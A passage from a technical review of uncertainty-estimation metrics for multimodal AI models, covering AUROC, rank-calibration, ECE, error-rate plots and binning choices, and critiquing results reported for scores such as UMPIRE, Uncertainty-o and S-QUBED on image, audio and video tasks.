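AUROC can also improve while coverage stays the same. Seifi and colleagues built a system that chose which score to use based on answer length, then added a rule that flagged every question on which the model would answer "unknown". The rule raised AUROC from 0.74 to 0.79 but left coverage at 48%. Most of the errors it caught were probably already too uncertain to be accepted, so raising their uncertainty scores corrected the order of many pairs of right and wrong answers without allowing the system to accept more answers.

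Grace and Wang (2026), in *Broadening Uncertainty Estimation for Audio Question Answering Across Methods, Formats, and Inputs*, tested four open-weight audio models on five multiple-choice benchmarks. They moved the correct option through every position, because some models are biased towards certain positions. The probability of the model's top first token had a higher mean AUROC than entropy over ten sampled answers (0.740 against 0.708), and it needed no extra runs.

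They then removed the options from four of the benchmarks and had a judge model mark the free answers. They left out the fifth, SAKURA, because many of its questions depend on the options. Mean accuracy on the four fell from 57.6% to 36.6%, but the scores still helped to find errors. Mean AUROC was 0.697 for semantic entropy, 0.694 for highest token entropy, and 0.693 for the share of samples that agreed with the main answer. These differences give little reason to generate ten extra samples, because they are much smaller than the variation between models and benchmarks, where semantic entropy alone ranged from 0.635 to 0.771.

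Grace and Wang also removed the audio from the multiple-choice questions. The average uncertainty score rose, as it should when a model loses its evidence, but AUROC fell by about 0.10. A score's average can therefore rise as it should when questions get harder, even as the score gets worse at distinguishing wrong answers from right ones.

### One threshold for several tasks

The last column of Seifi and colleagues' results comes from a test closer to deployment. For each model and method, they pooled up to 60 questions from each benchmark, chose the threshold that gave the most correct decisions on this sample, and applied it unchanged to every benchmark. A decision is correct if the system flags a wrong answer or accepts a right one. Coverage at 20% risk avoids the difficulty of choosing a threshold in advance, because it uses the labels of the test questions to find the best one.

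Here a better order did not always give better decisions. Highest token entropy had a higher AUROC than answering "unknown" (0.67 against 0.60), but its decisions were slightly worse. Both did only a little better than accepting every answer, which would have been correct 61.0% of the time. The differences are larger on individual benchmarks:

| Method | AUROC on ScienceQA | Correct decisions on ScienceQA | AUROC on MMMU | Correct decisions on MMMU |
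|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest token entropy | 0.79 | 85.7% | 0.72 | 56.1% |
| P(true) | 0.77 | 64.3% | 0.68 | 66.6% |
| Accept every answer | 0.50 | 84.9% | 0.50 | 45.8% |
| Flag every answer | 0.50 | 15.1% | 0.50 | 54.2% |

P(true) ordered the ScienceQA answers well, but using its threshold to decide which answers to accept did about 20 points worse than accepting them all. On MMMU, P(true) had the lower AUROC of the two scores but led to far better decisions.

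Seifi and colleagues write that all three of their main measures depend only on the ranking of the scores. This is true in that applying the same increasing function to all the scores would change no decision, because the threshold would move with them. But the threshold depends on the ranking of answers from all the benchmarks together, while AUROC on each benchmark compares only that benchmark's answers. Suppose right answers score 1 and wrong ones 2 on one benchmark, and right answers score 3 and wrong ones 4 on another. AUROC is 1 on both, but a threshold of 1.5 would flag every answer on the second.

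Flagging an answer increases the number of correct decisions only if the answer is more likely to be wrong than right. If the error rate rises with the score, the best threshold is therefore the score at which the error rate passes 50%. One threshold works for every task only if that score is about the same on each, which a good order within each task cannot ensure. The score doesn't have to be a probability, and the error rate doesn't have to rise linearly with it.

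Real deployment would probably be harder than this test, because the pooled sample included questions from every benchmark and could have included all 60 from LLaVA-Bench. *Improving Selective Visual Question Answering by Learning from Your Peers* (2023) warns that thresholds set for a given level of risk do not carry over to questions unlike those used to set them. It therefore uses a measure from Whitehead and colleagues that gives credit for right answers, subtracts a chosen penalty for wrong ones and gives zero for declining. The threshold is set on separate validation data, so a badly placed threshold lowers the score.

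An operator who only needs to send the most doubtful tenth of answers to staff can recompute the threshold from recent scores on each task. This keeps the workload constant, but the error rate among the accepted answers may change. To promise a particular error rate, the operator needs labels from the new task or a score whose values still correspond to the same error rates. Grace and Wang measured only AUROC, so their results don't show whether a threshold set on one audio task would work on another. They suggest that future work combine several uncertainty scores into a calibrated probability, so that a system can weigh the consequences of keeping, revising or withholding an answer.

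### Rank-calibration

A requirement between order and a straight line is that the error rate should always rise with the score, in any shape. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty in Language Models*, developed this idea for text-only models under the name rank-calibration. They state it in terms of quality, which can be a similarity to the reference answer instead of a verdict of right or wrong. Let q(s) be the average quality of answers with score s. A score is rank-calibrated if, for every s:

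P(S ≤ s) = P(q(S) ≥ q(s))

Here S is the score of a randomly drawn answer. If a score is among the lowest 10%, the average quality at that score, q(s), must be among the highest 10%. When answers are either right or wrong, q(s) equals 1 − r(s), so the error rate r(s) must rise with the score across its whole range.

The rank-calibration error (RCE) is the average gap between the two sides:

RCE = E |P(q(S′) ≥ q(S)) − P(S′ ≤ S)|

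S′ is the score of a second, independently drawn answer. To estimate RCE, Huang and colleagues divide the answers into bins of equal size. For each bin, they calculate the share of other bins with equal or better quality and compare it to the share of other bins with an equal or lower score.

Five bins with error rates of 0.05, 0.15, 0.30, 0.40 and 0.60, listed from lowest score to highest, have an RCE of zero. If the second and third error rates are swapped, one of the other four bins has a lower score than the second bin, but two have lower error rates, so the gap between the two fractions is 0.25. The third bin also has a gap of 0.25 and the rest have none, so the RCE is 0.50/5 = 0.10.

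Huang and colleagues object to ECE because it requires scores between 0 and 1, while the semantic entropies in their tests could exceed 100. They object to AUROC because it requires a threshold for counting an answer as correct. When they tested GPT-3.5-turbo on trivia questions, the negative log-probability of the answer looked worse than the other scores if the ROUGE-L threshold was below 0.2, but best if it was above 0.8.

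They also argue that AUROC and similar measures depend too much on how good the model is. Their example is the area under the accuracy-rejection curve, which is high for any uncertainty score if every answer has a quality above 0.9. This criticism is fair for rejection curves but weaker for AUROC, because a random score gets an AUROC of 0.5 whether the model is strong or weak.

Even without a cutoff for correctness, RCE still depends on the choice of quality measure. For Llama-2-chat answers sampled at temperature 1 on the reading benchmark SQuAD, semantic entropy had an RCE of 0.098 when a language model compared the answers with the references, and 0.274 under METEOR, a measure of text overlap.

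RCE also has a weakness, because it uses the ranks of the bins but ignores the distances between them. Bins with error rates of 0.28, 0.29, 0.30, 0.31 and 0.32 give an RCE of zero, although the AUROC is only 0.52 and the score is almost useless for choosing answers to review. With 200 answers in each bin, chance would typically move each measured rate by about three percentage points, so the estimated RCE would rarely be zero in practice. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not thoroughly analysed the statistical behaviour of their estimate.

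The paper's main theorem supports the claim that magnitudes can be assigned to scores later. If each answer is either right or wrong and a score is rank-calibrated, exactly one strictly decreasing function turns it into a calibrated confidence. This function, q, maps each score to the share of answers with that score that are right. But neither RCE nor ECE can be predicted from the other, because for any two values above 0 and up to 0.5, some confidence score has the first as its RCE and the second as its ECE.

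Labelled data can sometimes correct the order of the scores as well as their magnitude. If the error rate dips as the score rises, Platt scaling can't fix it, because it keeps the order. Huang and colleagues instead replace each score with the average quality of its bin on labelled data, which can reorder the bins. For GPT-3.5-turbo on the trivia questions at temperature 1, this reduced the RCE of semantic entropy from 0.209 to 0.047, with quality measured by METEOR.

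### What a straight line would add

Lau and colleagues give an argument for risk-linearity that also works as a reply to rank-calibration, which they do not discuss. They write that, of two scores with the same AUROC, the poorer one may give only the right order, while the better one also indicates how likely an error is. *FUSE* similarly requires a good score both to separate right from wrong answers and to match the error rate.

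Suppose an operator has checked a sample of answers and found error rates of 5% at a score of 1 and 15% at a score of 3. If the score is rank-calibrated, the operator knows that the error rate is between 5% and 15% at a score of 2 and above 15% at a score of 5. If the score is also risk-linear, the operator can predict error rates of 10% at 2 and 25% at 5. The prediction at 5 is especially useful when few high-scoring answers have been labelled.

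A defender of rank-calibration can answer that the operator needed labels to find the two rates and could use more labels to fit a rising curve of any shape. Without labels, the operator can't tell whether the error rate follows a straight line. Risk-linearity therefore helps most when an operator has a few labels and good evidence from similar tasks that the line is straight.

Lau and colleagues say that if the error rate rises in a straight line with the score, users can adjust a threshold and expect a proportionate change in the error rate. This holds for answers at the threshold, but the error rate among all accepted answers also depends on how many answers have each score. If 900 answers score near 1 and 100 score near 3, accepting the second group raises the overall error rate only from 5% to 6%, even though 15% of the added answers are wrong.

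## How to draw and read a plot of error rate against score

An error-rate plot shows each bin's error rate against its score. Readers can see whether the points lie on a rising line and whether that line is the diagonal. Most researchers call the plot a reliability diagram or a calibration plot, and many put confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical one, which rotates the picture by 180 degrees. A bin whose error rate is higher than its score lies above the diagonal in an error-rate plot and below it in a plot of accuracy against confidence.

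### Drawing the plot

The program sorts the answers by score, divides them into bins, counts the errors in each bin and draws one point per bin. *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) describes two ways to set the bins. Equal-width bins each cover the same length of the scale, but some may contain only a few answers. Equal-count bins each contain the same number of answers, but cover a long stretch of the scale where scores are sparse.

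Equal-count bins work poorly when many answers have the same score. In Seifi and colleagues' tests, about 80% of the readable replies stated the maximum confidence. If a program put such answers into 50 equal-count bins, about 40 of the bins would have an uncertainty score of 0, and their points would form a vertical stack. Those points would differ only because of how the program ordered the ties. It is better to put all answers with the same score into one bin, even if that bin is much larger than the others.

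Each bin also needs a horizontal position. Lau and colleagues use the highest score in the bin. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of text-only models on science questions, uses the midpoint of the bin's range when computing the correlation between confidence and accuracy. It leaves out empty bins and gives the others equal weight, so a bin with three answers counts as much as one with a thousand.

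Plotting each bin at its highest score instead of its average moves every point to the right. If a perfectly calibrated score is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and divided into ten equal bins, the lowest bin has an average score and an error rate of 0.05, but its highest score is 0.10. Every bin has the same 0.05 gap, so the ECE comes out as 0.05 even though the score is perfectly calibrated. With 50 bins, the gap is 0.01.

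A single extreme score can distort the correlation more. In the ECE example, the five bins have scores of 1 to 5, error rates of 5%, 15%, 30%, 40% and 60%, and a correlation of 0.99. Suppose each bin contains 100 answers, and one answer in the top bin has a score of 21 instead of 5. Plotting each bin at its highest score moves the top bin to 21 and lowers the correlation to 0.86. With average scores, the top bin moves only to 5.16 and the correlation stays above 0.99. The average is the safer choice for both measures.

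The last element is a reference line. For scores between 0 and 1 it is the diagonal, where score and error rate are equal. For raw scores the diagonal has no meaning, and the program fits a straight line through the points instead. For the original five bins the least-squares line is:

r(s) = −0.105 + 0.135s

The line gives a negative error rate at a score of 0, which is impossible, so it applies only within the range of scores in the data. After min-max scaling, the same line becomes r(p) = 0.03 + 0.54p. The points lie almost exactly on this line, but it rises only about half as steeply as the diagonal.

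### Curves, plateaus, jumps and shallow slopes

If the points bend upwards, the error rate grows slowly at low scores and quickly at high ones. Raising the threshold by one unit then adds more risk at the top of the scale than at the bottom. The bend depends on the units. UMPIRE is the logarithm of a volume, and a plot against the volume itself would have a different shape, although the answers would stay in the same order.

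On a plateau, answers with quite different scores are equally likely to be wrong. Moving the threshold along it changes how many answers go to a reviewer, but not their chance of being wrong. A plateau at the left of the plot, well above zero, probably comes from errors that the model repeats confidently. A plateau at the right, well below 100%, may mean that the score has reached its maximum or that the model is guessing.

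A late jump in error rate means that the score picks out one risky group but does not separate the rest by risk. Suppose ten bins have scores of 1 to 10, and the error rate is 10% in the first nine and 90% in the last. The CPC is 0.52. If one extreme score moves the last bin to 50, the CPC rises to 0.98, even though the other nine bins still have the same error rate. An outlier can raise the correlation as well as lower it, and this is easy to see in the plot but not from the CPC alone.

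When the slope is shallow, the most doubtful answers are wrong only slightly more often than the least doubtful. If the error rate rises in a straight line from 25% to 35%, the CPC is 1, but with evenly spread scores the AUROC is only 0.54. Plotting software often fits the vertical axis to the data, which makes a shallow slope look steep. An axis that always runs from 0 to 100% avoids this.

### The plots for UMPIRE and Uncertainty-o

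Lau and colleagues plot error rate against score on three sets of image questions, VQAv2, OKVQA and AdVQA, and conclude that UMPIRE has the strongest linear relationship with error. The correlations for three of the scores they compared were:

| Score | CPC on VQAv2 | CPC on OKVQA | CPC on AdVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| UMPIRE | 0.945 | 0.967 | 0.980 |
| EigenScore | 0.939 | 0.852 | 0.892 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.626 | 0.719 | 0.870 |

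UMPIRE and EigenScore are almost equal on VQAv2, so the case for UMPIRE's straighter line rests on the other two sets.

A variant of UMPIRE shows why a reader should check how close the points are to the diagonal as well as how straight a line they form. Lau and colleagues replaced the probability of each whole answer with an average probability per token. On VQAv2, the points formed a straighter line, with CPC rising from 0.946 to 0.986, but they also moved further from the diagonal, with ECE after min-max scaling rising from 0.038 to 0.062.

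The plot for Uncertainty-o, the score that Zhang and colleagues propose, is harder to reconcile with the measured ECE. It shows results for the model OneLLM answering questions about recordings in the audio benchmark ClothoV2. The caption describes the score as "more closely aligned with the error rate in each bin" than semantic entropy. Uncertainty-o has an ECE of 21.3%, against 23.7% for semantic entropy and 24.2% for stated confidence. That is only 2.4 percentage points better than semantic entropy, and the scores still differ from the error rate in each bin by over 21 points on average. OneLLM answered 45.5% of the questions correctly, so giving every answer a score of 0.5 would produce an ECE of about 4.5%. The better evidence for Uncertainty-o on this benchmark is its AUROC of 0.777, against 0.621 for semantic entropy.

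Points can look close to the diagonal while the ECE is high, because every bin has the same visual weight in a plot, but ECE weights bins by the number of answers in them. This probably matters for Uncertainty-o. By default it uses five answers per question, and its score depends on the sizes of the clusters they form. From all five together to all five apart, the only possible scores are 0, 0.31, 0.42, 0.59, 0.66, 0.83 and 1. If 40% of the answers scored 0 and half of those were wrong, that point would add 0.20 to the ECE, even if the other six were exactly on the diagonal.

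The natural plot for a score like this has one point per value and no bins. It should also show how many answers each point represents. Müller and colleagues print the count on every bin and shade fuller bins darker, and other authors draw a histogram under the plot.

### Binned and unbinned correlation

Each point is an average over a bin of answers, so the plot does not show how much the scores of right and wrong answers overlap. On VQAv2, the correlation between UMPIRE score and error was 0.945 across bins but 0.517 across single answers, with wrong answers counted as 1 and right answers as 0.

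Most of this drop is unavoidable. Suppose a score p is perfectly calibrated and spread evenly from 0 to 1, and y is that 1 or 0. The variance of p is 1/12. Half the answers are wrong, so the variance of y is 1/4. The covariance of p and y equals the variance of p, because the average of y at each score is p. The correlation is therefore:

(1/12) / (√(1/12) × √(1/4)) = 1/√3 ≈ 0.58

No rescaling can raise this correlation, because a single answer is either right or wrong and the score gives only its probability. The correlation is lower still when the risk covers a narrower range. If the risk is spread evenly from 5% to 35%, a perfect line gives a single-answer correlation of only 0.22. A low unbinned correlation is therefore no evidence against a straight line. This calculation supports Lau and colleagues' claim that it reflects discrimination more than linearity.

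The unbinned figures change the comparison between scores. On VQAv2, EigenScore (0.530) and semantic entropy (0.522) were slightly ahead of UMPIRE (0.517), although UMPIRE had the highest average over five sets of image questions.

On OKVQA, semantic entropy had a single-answer correlation of 0.356 but a CPC of only 0.288. This is odd because averaging removes chance variation and normally raises a correlation greatly. The most likely cause is the position of the bins, since a few very high entropies could move the last points far to the right when each bin is plotted at its highest score. If so, the low CPC reflects the plotting rule more than semantic entropy itself.

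The single-answer correlation, ρ, also gives a useful check on the CPC. If the relationship is a perfect line, a share ρ² of the variance in right and wrong answers comes from differences in risk, and the remaining 1 − ρ² is chance. Averaging n answers in each bin divides the chance part by n, so the correlation across bins should be about:

√(ρ² / (ρ² + (1 − ρ²)/n))

With the 50 bins that Lau and colleagues mainly use, the formula gives these values for UMPIRE:

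| Benchmark | Answers per bin | Single-answer correlation | CPC expected from a perfect line | Reported CPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 | 300 | 0.517 | 0.995 | 0.945 |
| AdVQA | 200 | 0.493 | 0.992 | 0.980 |
| OKVQA | 100 | 0.420 | 0.977 | 0.967 |
| MathVista | 20 | 0.479 | 0.925 | 0.839 |
| VQA-RAD | 9 | 0.524 | 0.879 | 0.802 |

UMPIRE's points lie close to a straight line on AdVQA and OKVQA. On VQAv2, the shortfall of 0.05 is far larger than chance would produce with 300 answers per bin, so either the relationship is curved or extreme scores have shifted some of the points. VQA-RAD, the radiology set, has the highest single-answer correlation of the five sets but the lowest CPC. Much of that contrast comes from having only nine answers in each bin, so CPCs from small and large benchmarks are not directly comparable.

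### Too few answers per bin

Small bins also inflate ECE. By chance, some measured error rates fall above the true rate and others below it. ECE uses the absolute size of each gap, so these deviations add up instead of cancelling.

VQA-RAD's 450 questions leave nine in each of 50 equal bins. Suppose the score is perfectly calibrated and spread evenly from 0 to 1. In a bin with a true error rate of p, the standard deviation of the observed rate is √(p(1 − p)/9), or about 17 percentage points when p is 0.5. The average absolute deviation is about 0.80 times the standard deviation, and the average of √(p(1 − p)) over all values of p is π/8, or 0.393. The expected ECE is therefore:

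0.80 × 0.393 / 3 ≈ 0.10

Chance also lowers the correlation. The true error rates of the bins have a variance of 1/12, or 0.083, and chance adds an average of (1/6)/9, or 0.019, so the expected correlation is √(0.083/0.102), about 0.90. It would be lower if the true error rates covered less of the scale. If they ran from 20% to 80%, even a perfect line would have an expected correlation of 0.74.

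The same calculation for all five sets gives the ECE that a perfect score would show by chance:

| Benchmark | Expected ECE of a perfect score | UMPIRE's ECE |
|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 | 0.018 | 0.043 |
| AdVQA | 0.022 | 0.042 |
| OKVQA | 0.031 | 0.053 |
| MathVista | 0.070 | 0.109 |
| VQA-RAD | 0.104 | 0.104 |

UMPIRE's ECE on VQA-RAD equals the ECE expected from a perfectly calibrated score. This is weak evidence that UMPIRE is well calibrated there, because the test can't distinguish a perfectly calibrated score from one that is 5 percentage points too high in nearly every bin, which would have an expected ECE of about 0.11. The test can still detect large errors, such as semantic entropy's ECE of 0.379 on the same questions, which chance can't explain.

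Other tables in the paper give UMPIRE an ECE of 0.072 or 0.067 on VQA-RAD, with CPCs of 0.81 and 0.91. These ECEs are surprisingly low, because with 50 bins and 450 questions, even a perfectly calibrated score would have an ECE of about 0.104, varying by only about 0.012 between samples. A score with risks concentrated near 0 and 1 would have a lower expected ECE, but its AUROC would be higher than the 0.83 that evenly spread risks give, and UMPIRE's was about 0.80.

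The most likely explanation is that these tables use fewer bins, since 20 bins would reduce the expected ECE to 0.066. The ECEs after Platt scaling also suggest fewer bins. They were computed on the 360 questions left after labelling 20%. With 50 bins, a perfectly calibrated score would have an ECE of about 0.12 on those questions, but all five methods had ECEs between 0.060 and 0.080. Checking how the published code forms the bins for each table should settle the question. Until then, a difference of 0.03 between two ECEs on VQA-RAD should carry little weight.

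The choice of bins can also change how a plot looks. In *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020) plotted 86 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, using 9, 10 and then 11 equal-width bins. The three plots looked drastically different, and the one with 10 bins had a sharp spike near a forecast of 0.25, caused by a bin with few forecasts. Larger samples reduce this problem. Lau and colleagues varied the number of bins on 3,000 AdVQA questions, and UMPIRE had the best CPC and ECE at every number tested.

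### Consistency bars

Error bars help a reader judge whether a point is off the line by chance. Dimitriadis and colleagues credit Bröcker and Smith (2007) with a method for drawing consistency bars, which show how far the points would scatter if the score were perfectly calibrated.

The program treats each answer's score as its true probability of error and randomly labels the answer right or wrong with that probability. It then computes each bin's error rate from these labels. After many repetitions, it draws a bar over the range that contains the middle 90% of the results for each bin. At a score of 0.5, the bar runs from 22% to 78% with nine answers in the bin, and from about 45% to 55% with 300. If a point lies outside its bar, calibration error is a more plausible explanation than chance. But about one point in ten will fall outside its bar even when the score is perfectly calibrated,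 so a plot with 50 bins may have about five such points.

The bars sit around the diagonal, so they test calibration. To test risk-linearity, the program can draw the random labels from the fitted line, refit the line each time and measure how far the points scatter around it. It can also use the simulated labels to compute the ECE or CPC that chance alone would produce, without assuming that risk is evenly spread.

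Confidence intervals surround the observed points and show where the true error rates may lie. Müller and colleagues compute them by bootstrapping. They draw answers from the data at random, with replacement, recompute the plot, and repeat this 1,000 times. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) prefers consistency bands by default, because they directly show whether a gap from the diagonal could be due to chance.

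The methods that Dimitriadis and colleagues describe assume that the answers are independent, or at least interchangeable. That assumption may fail when a benchmark includes several questions about one photograph, because a model that misreads the photograph may get all of them wrong. The confidence intervals would then be too narrow. Resampling whole photographs instead of single questions would be a sensible correction.

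### Isotonic plots

Dimitriadis and colleagues use isotonic regression to avoid choosing bins by hand. They assume only that the error rate never falls as the score rises, and they set the bin boundaries from the data. Isotonic regression also produces the kind of rising step function that Seifi and colleagues fitted to their scores.

The algorithm can be followed by hand. Take the ten ranked answers from the AUROC example, with errors in places 4, 7, 9 and 10:

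0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1

The error in place 4 comes before a right answer, so the sequence falls there. The algorithm merges the two into a group with an error rate of 1/2. Place 6 is also right, which is lower than 1/2, so it joins the group and the rate becomes 1/3. The answers in places 7 and 8 merge in the same way, with a rate of 1/2. The result never falls:

| Places | Error rate |
|---|---|
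| 1 to 3 | 0 |
| 4 to 6 | 1/3 |
| 7 and 8 | 1/2 |
| 9 and 10 | 1 |

Each group becomes a flat section of the plot, and straight lines join the sections. Two researchers with the same data will get the same plot, and sparse regions can no longer produce isolated spikes. The method forms the groups using only the order of the scores, so it also works for raw scores such as UMPIRE, with a fitted line in place of the diagonal.

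It has two drawbacks for judging shape. If the error rate dips in the middle of the range, the dip appears as a flat section, as *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (2021) points out, and a reader might mistake it for a plateau. The ends are also unreliable in small samples. In the example, the error rate of 0 is based on three answers and the rate of 100% on two. When nearly every score is different, the error in the estimated rate shrinks with the cube root of the sample size, so halving it takes eight times as many answers. When the score has only a few possible values, halving it takes four times as many.

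Dimitriadis and colleagues also measure miscalibration by subtracting the Brier score of the plot's isotonic error rates from the Brier score of the original scores. The difference can't be negative, because the algorithm picks the function of the score that has the lowest Brier score among those that never decrease, and the original score is itself one of those functions. In a finite sample, even a perfectly calibrated score will usually get a small positive value, so this measure, like ECE, needs to be compared with the values expected by chance.

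### Smooth calibration error

Another way to avoid bins is to plot, at each score t, a weighted average of the errors among nearby answers, with full weight for answers that score exactly t and less for those further away. With a Gaussian kernel (a bell-shaped weighting curve) of width σ, an answer whose score is σ away from t gets 61% of the full weight, and one 2σ away gets 14%. A small change in an answer's score changes its weight only slightly, whereas with bins it can move the answer across an edge and change two points on the plot.

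*A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) describes smooth ECE (SmoothECE), which uses a kernel to smooth the difference between each label and its score instead of the labels. Near 0 and 1, where part of the kernel would extend past the end of the scale, the method reflects that part back inside. It automatically searches for the kernel width σ that equals the resulting calibration error, so worse calibrated scores get wider smoothing. Bootstrapping gives a margin of error.

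Choosing a width involves the same compromise as choosing bins. *How Flawed Is ECE?* (2024) studies a related measure that adds random noise to a model's raw outputs before computing the calibration error. The bound on its sampling error scales as 1/√(nσ), where n is the number of answers and σ is the scale of the noise. Halving σ to see finer detail therefore requires twice as many answers to keep the same bound.

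In practice smoothing may change little. *Calibration without labels in multiple testing* (2026) adapted the smoothed plot to a statistical problem, using a smoothing width of 0.1, and got a result that mostly agreed with the binned version. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) found that SmoothECE plots still exposed problems with one method of recalibrating image classifiers, but made it much harder to compare two others. One practical advantage of SmoothECE plots over a row of equal dots is that the thickness of the curve shows how many answers have each score.

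### Correcting for chance and testing for curvature

None of these plots removes the upward bias of ECE in small samples. The simplest remedy is to print the expected ECE of a perfect score next to the observed one. A correction is also possible if the program squares the gaps. For a bin of n answers with score p and observed error rate r, the corrected squared gap is:

(p − r)² − r(1 − r)/(n − 1)

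The subtracted term equals, on average, the part of the squared gap that comes from chance. Some bins will have negative values, and the program must keep them because dropping them would bring the bias back. For a perfectly calibrated score, the average over bins is then zero, apart from chance. This average measures squared error, so it is not directly comparable with ECE.

A high CPC does not rule out a bend, so anyone who claims a straight line should test for one. With five evenly spaced bins, a quick test multiplies the error rates by 2, −1, −2, −1 and 2 and adds the results. The sum is zero for any straight line and positive for an upward bend. For error rates of 5%, 15%, 30%, 40% and 60%:

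0.10 − 0.15 − 0.60 − 0.40 + 1.20 = 0.15

With 200 answers in each bin, the standard error of this sum is about 0.11, so the bend could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 in each bin, the standard error is about 0.05, and the same sum would be good evidence of a curve, even though the CPC is 0.99 in both cases.

For unbinned data, the program can fit the error labels with a linear regression on the score and its square, and test whether the coefficient of the squared term is zero. Logistic regression is unsuitable here because it would test for a curve in the log odds, and error rates that follow a straight line are curved on that scale.

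The slope and intercept should be reported with the correlation, because the CPC is the same for a steep line and a shallow one. For the five bins after min-max scaling, a slope of 0.54 and an intercept of 0.03 mean that the fitted error rate rises from about 3% to 57% as the scaled score goes from 0 to 1. Since one outlier can change a min-max scale, the fitted error rates at the 5th and 95th percentiles of the scores are a more robust summary.

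### A checklist for error-rate plots

- Compare the number of answers with the number of bins. With fewer than about 100 answers per bin, expect chance alone to add 0.03 or more to the ECE.
- Find out whether each bin sits at its average, middle or highest score, and look for a last point far to the right of the others.
- Look for counts, a histogram or shading that shows how many answers each point represents.
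- Check that the vertical axis runs from 0 to 100%, and that the diagonal appears only when the scores lie between 0 and 1.
- Look for consistency bars, or simulate them from the scores.
- Read the slope, the intercept and a test for curvature alongside the CPC.
- Redraw the plot with a different number of bins or as an isotonic plot, and distrust any feature that disappears.

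## Images, audio and video as outputs

If a user asks a model for a picture of a dog on a beach, many different pictures would be correct, and many others would be only partly wrong. Researchers can't calculate an error rate for such outputs until they choose a measure of quality and a cut-off below which an output counts as wrong.

Output quality can be treated as a continuous number or split by a cut-off into acceptable and unacceptable. With continuous quality, risk-linearity requires average quality to fall linearly as the uncertainty score rises, and the ordering criterion requires better outputs to get lower scores. Calibration has no equivalent for continuous quality, because a similarity of 0.3 between a picture and its prompt is not a probability. A cut-off makes it possible to compute error rates, AUROC and ECE, but the results depend on where it is set.

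### Correlation with CLIP and CLAP similarity

Lau and colleagues treat quality as continuous and measure it with CLIP, a model that turns images and text into vectors in a shared space. Matching pictures and captions have vectors that point in similar directions. CLAP does the same for sound and text.

The researchers tested two models that generate several kinds of data, NExT-GPT and AnyGPT. The image prompts were 500 captions from MS-COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, and the audio prompts came from the test set of AudioCaps, a collection of captioned sounds. They computed the uncertainty scores from ten samples per prompt and correlated them with the negative similarity between the low-temperature output and its prompt.

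Semantic entropy was left out because it needs text outputs. For images, the comparison included PUNC, a method that Franchi, Nguyen Trong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding and Quantifying Uncertainty for Text-to-Image Generation*, designed for pictures. PUNC has a second model write a caption for the generated picture, and treats a poor match between this caption and the prompt as a sign of uncertainty. An earlier version of the UMPIRE paper lists the correlations:

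| Score | Images, AnyGPT | Images, NExT-GPT | Audio, NExT-GPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| UMPIRE | 0.815 ± 0.034 | 0.692 ± 0.097 | 0.759 ± 0.075 |
| EigenScore | 0.330 ± 0.016 | 0.616 ± 0.017 | 0.504 ± 0.409 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.166 ± 0.098 | 0.365 ± 0.127 | 0.741 ± 0.142 |
| PUNC | 0.440 ± 0.028 | 0.453 ± 0.029 | images only |

UMPIRE has the highest correlation in every column, but its lead is clear only for AnyGPT. For NExT-GPT, on both images and audio, UMPIRE's lead over the next-best score is smaller than the reported spread.

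Lau and colleagues say they computed these correlations in a similar way to CPC, which suggests that they averaged over bins, but they do not say so explicitly. With 500 images in 50 bins, each bin would hold ten images. If the relationship is linear, a correlation of 0.815 across such bins corresponds to only about 0.41 across single images. The score would then account for about 17% of the variation in similarity between images, compared with 66% if the 0.815 was computed across single images.

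This experiment tests linearity but not calibration. A more basic problem is that CLIP similarity needs only the prompt and the picture, so an operator can compute it as soon as the picture exists, without a reference answer or ten more pictures. Negative CLIP similarity is therefore an uncertainty score itself, and its correlation with the test target is exactly 1. UMPIRE is worth the extra computation only if it predicts something that CLIP misses, such as whether a person would reject the picture, but this experiment used no human ratings.

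### Rank correlation for video

*How Confident are Video Models?* (Mei, Shorinwa and Majumdar, 2025) also measures quality on a continuous scale, but it tests for a rank-order relationship between uncertainty and quality instead of a linear one. Its score, S-QUBED, separates uncertainty caused by a vague prompt from uncertainty caused by the model's lack of knowledge. "A cat doing something" is vague, since the cat could be jumping, eating or meowing. A model trained only on videos of cats and dogs would lack the knowledge to show a roaring lion.

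To measure vagueness, a language model writes more detailed prompts that fit the original, and the program computes how widely their embeddings spread. To measure lack of knowledge, the video model makes several videos from each detailed prompt, and the program computes the spread of the videos' embeddings. The total is:

h(V | ℓ) = h(V | Z) + h(Z | ℓ)

Here ℓ is the original prompt, Z is a detailed prompt, V is a video and h is entropy. By the chain rule for entropy, the sum on the right is the entropy of the detailed prompt and the video together. It equals the entropy of the video alone only if h(Z | V, ℓ) is zero. Otherwise, the sum may include differences in wording that don't affect the video.

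Scoring a single prompt took 100 videos, because the experiments used ten detailed prompts and ten videos for each. Even with that many samples, the method can miss an error that the model repeats. In the paper's opening example, a model asked to show "Jeff Einstein" walking on a beach shows Albert Einstein. If the model did this in every sample, the knowledge term would be low.

Mei and colleagues argue that ECE does not suit video because it requires answers that are either right or wrong. They use Kendall's τ, which compares every pair of outputs:

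τ = (C − D)/(C + D)

Without ties, Kendall's τ is (C − D)/(C + D), where C is the number of pairs in which the output with the higher uncertainty score also has the higher quality, and D is the number in which it has the lower quality. A good uncertainty score should have a τ close to −1. If τ is −0.2, the score puts 60% of pairs in the correct order. Kendall's τ measures how well the score ranks outputs by continuous quality, roughly as AUROC measures how well it ranks right and wrong answers.

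They reject Pearson's correlation because it assumes a linear relationship and normally distributed data, and Spearman's rank correlation because they consider it too sensitive to outliers. The linearity objection is sound if a user needs only the order. The other two objections are weaker. Pearson's correlation can be computed for data with any distribution, although the usual significance test assumes normality. Spearman's correlation uses ranks, so an extreme value counts only as the highest or lowest rank.

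Like rank-calibration, τ tests only order and ignores magnitudes, although Mei and colleagues call it a measure of calibration. Suppose five videos with uncertainty scores of 1 to 5 have similarities of 0.34, 0.33, 0.32, 0.31 and 0.10. Kendall's τ is −1, a perfect result, while the Pearson correlation is −0.78. The last video is far worse than the others, but τ would be the same if its similarity were 0.30.

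### How Uncertainty-o labels its outputs

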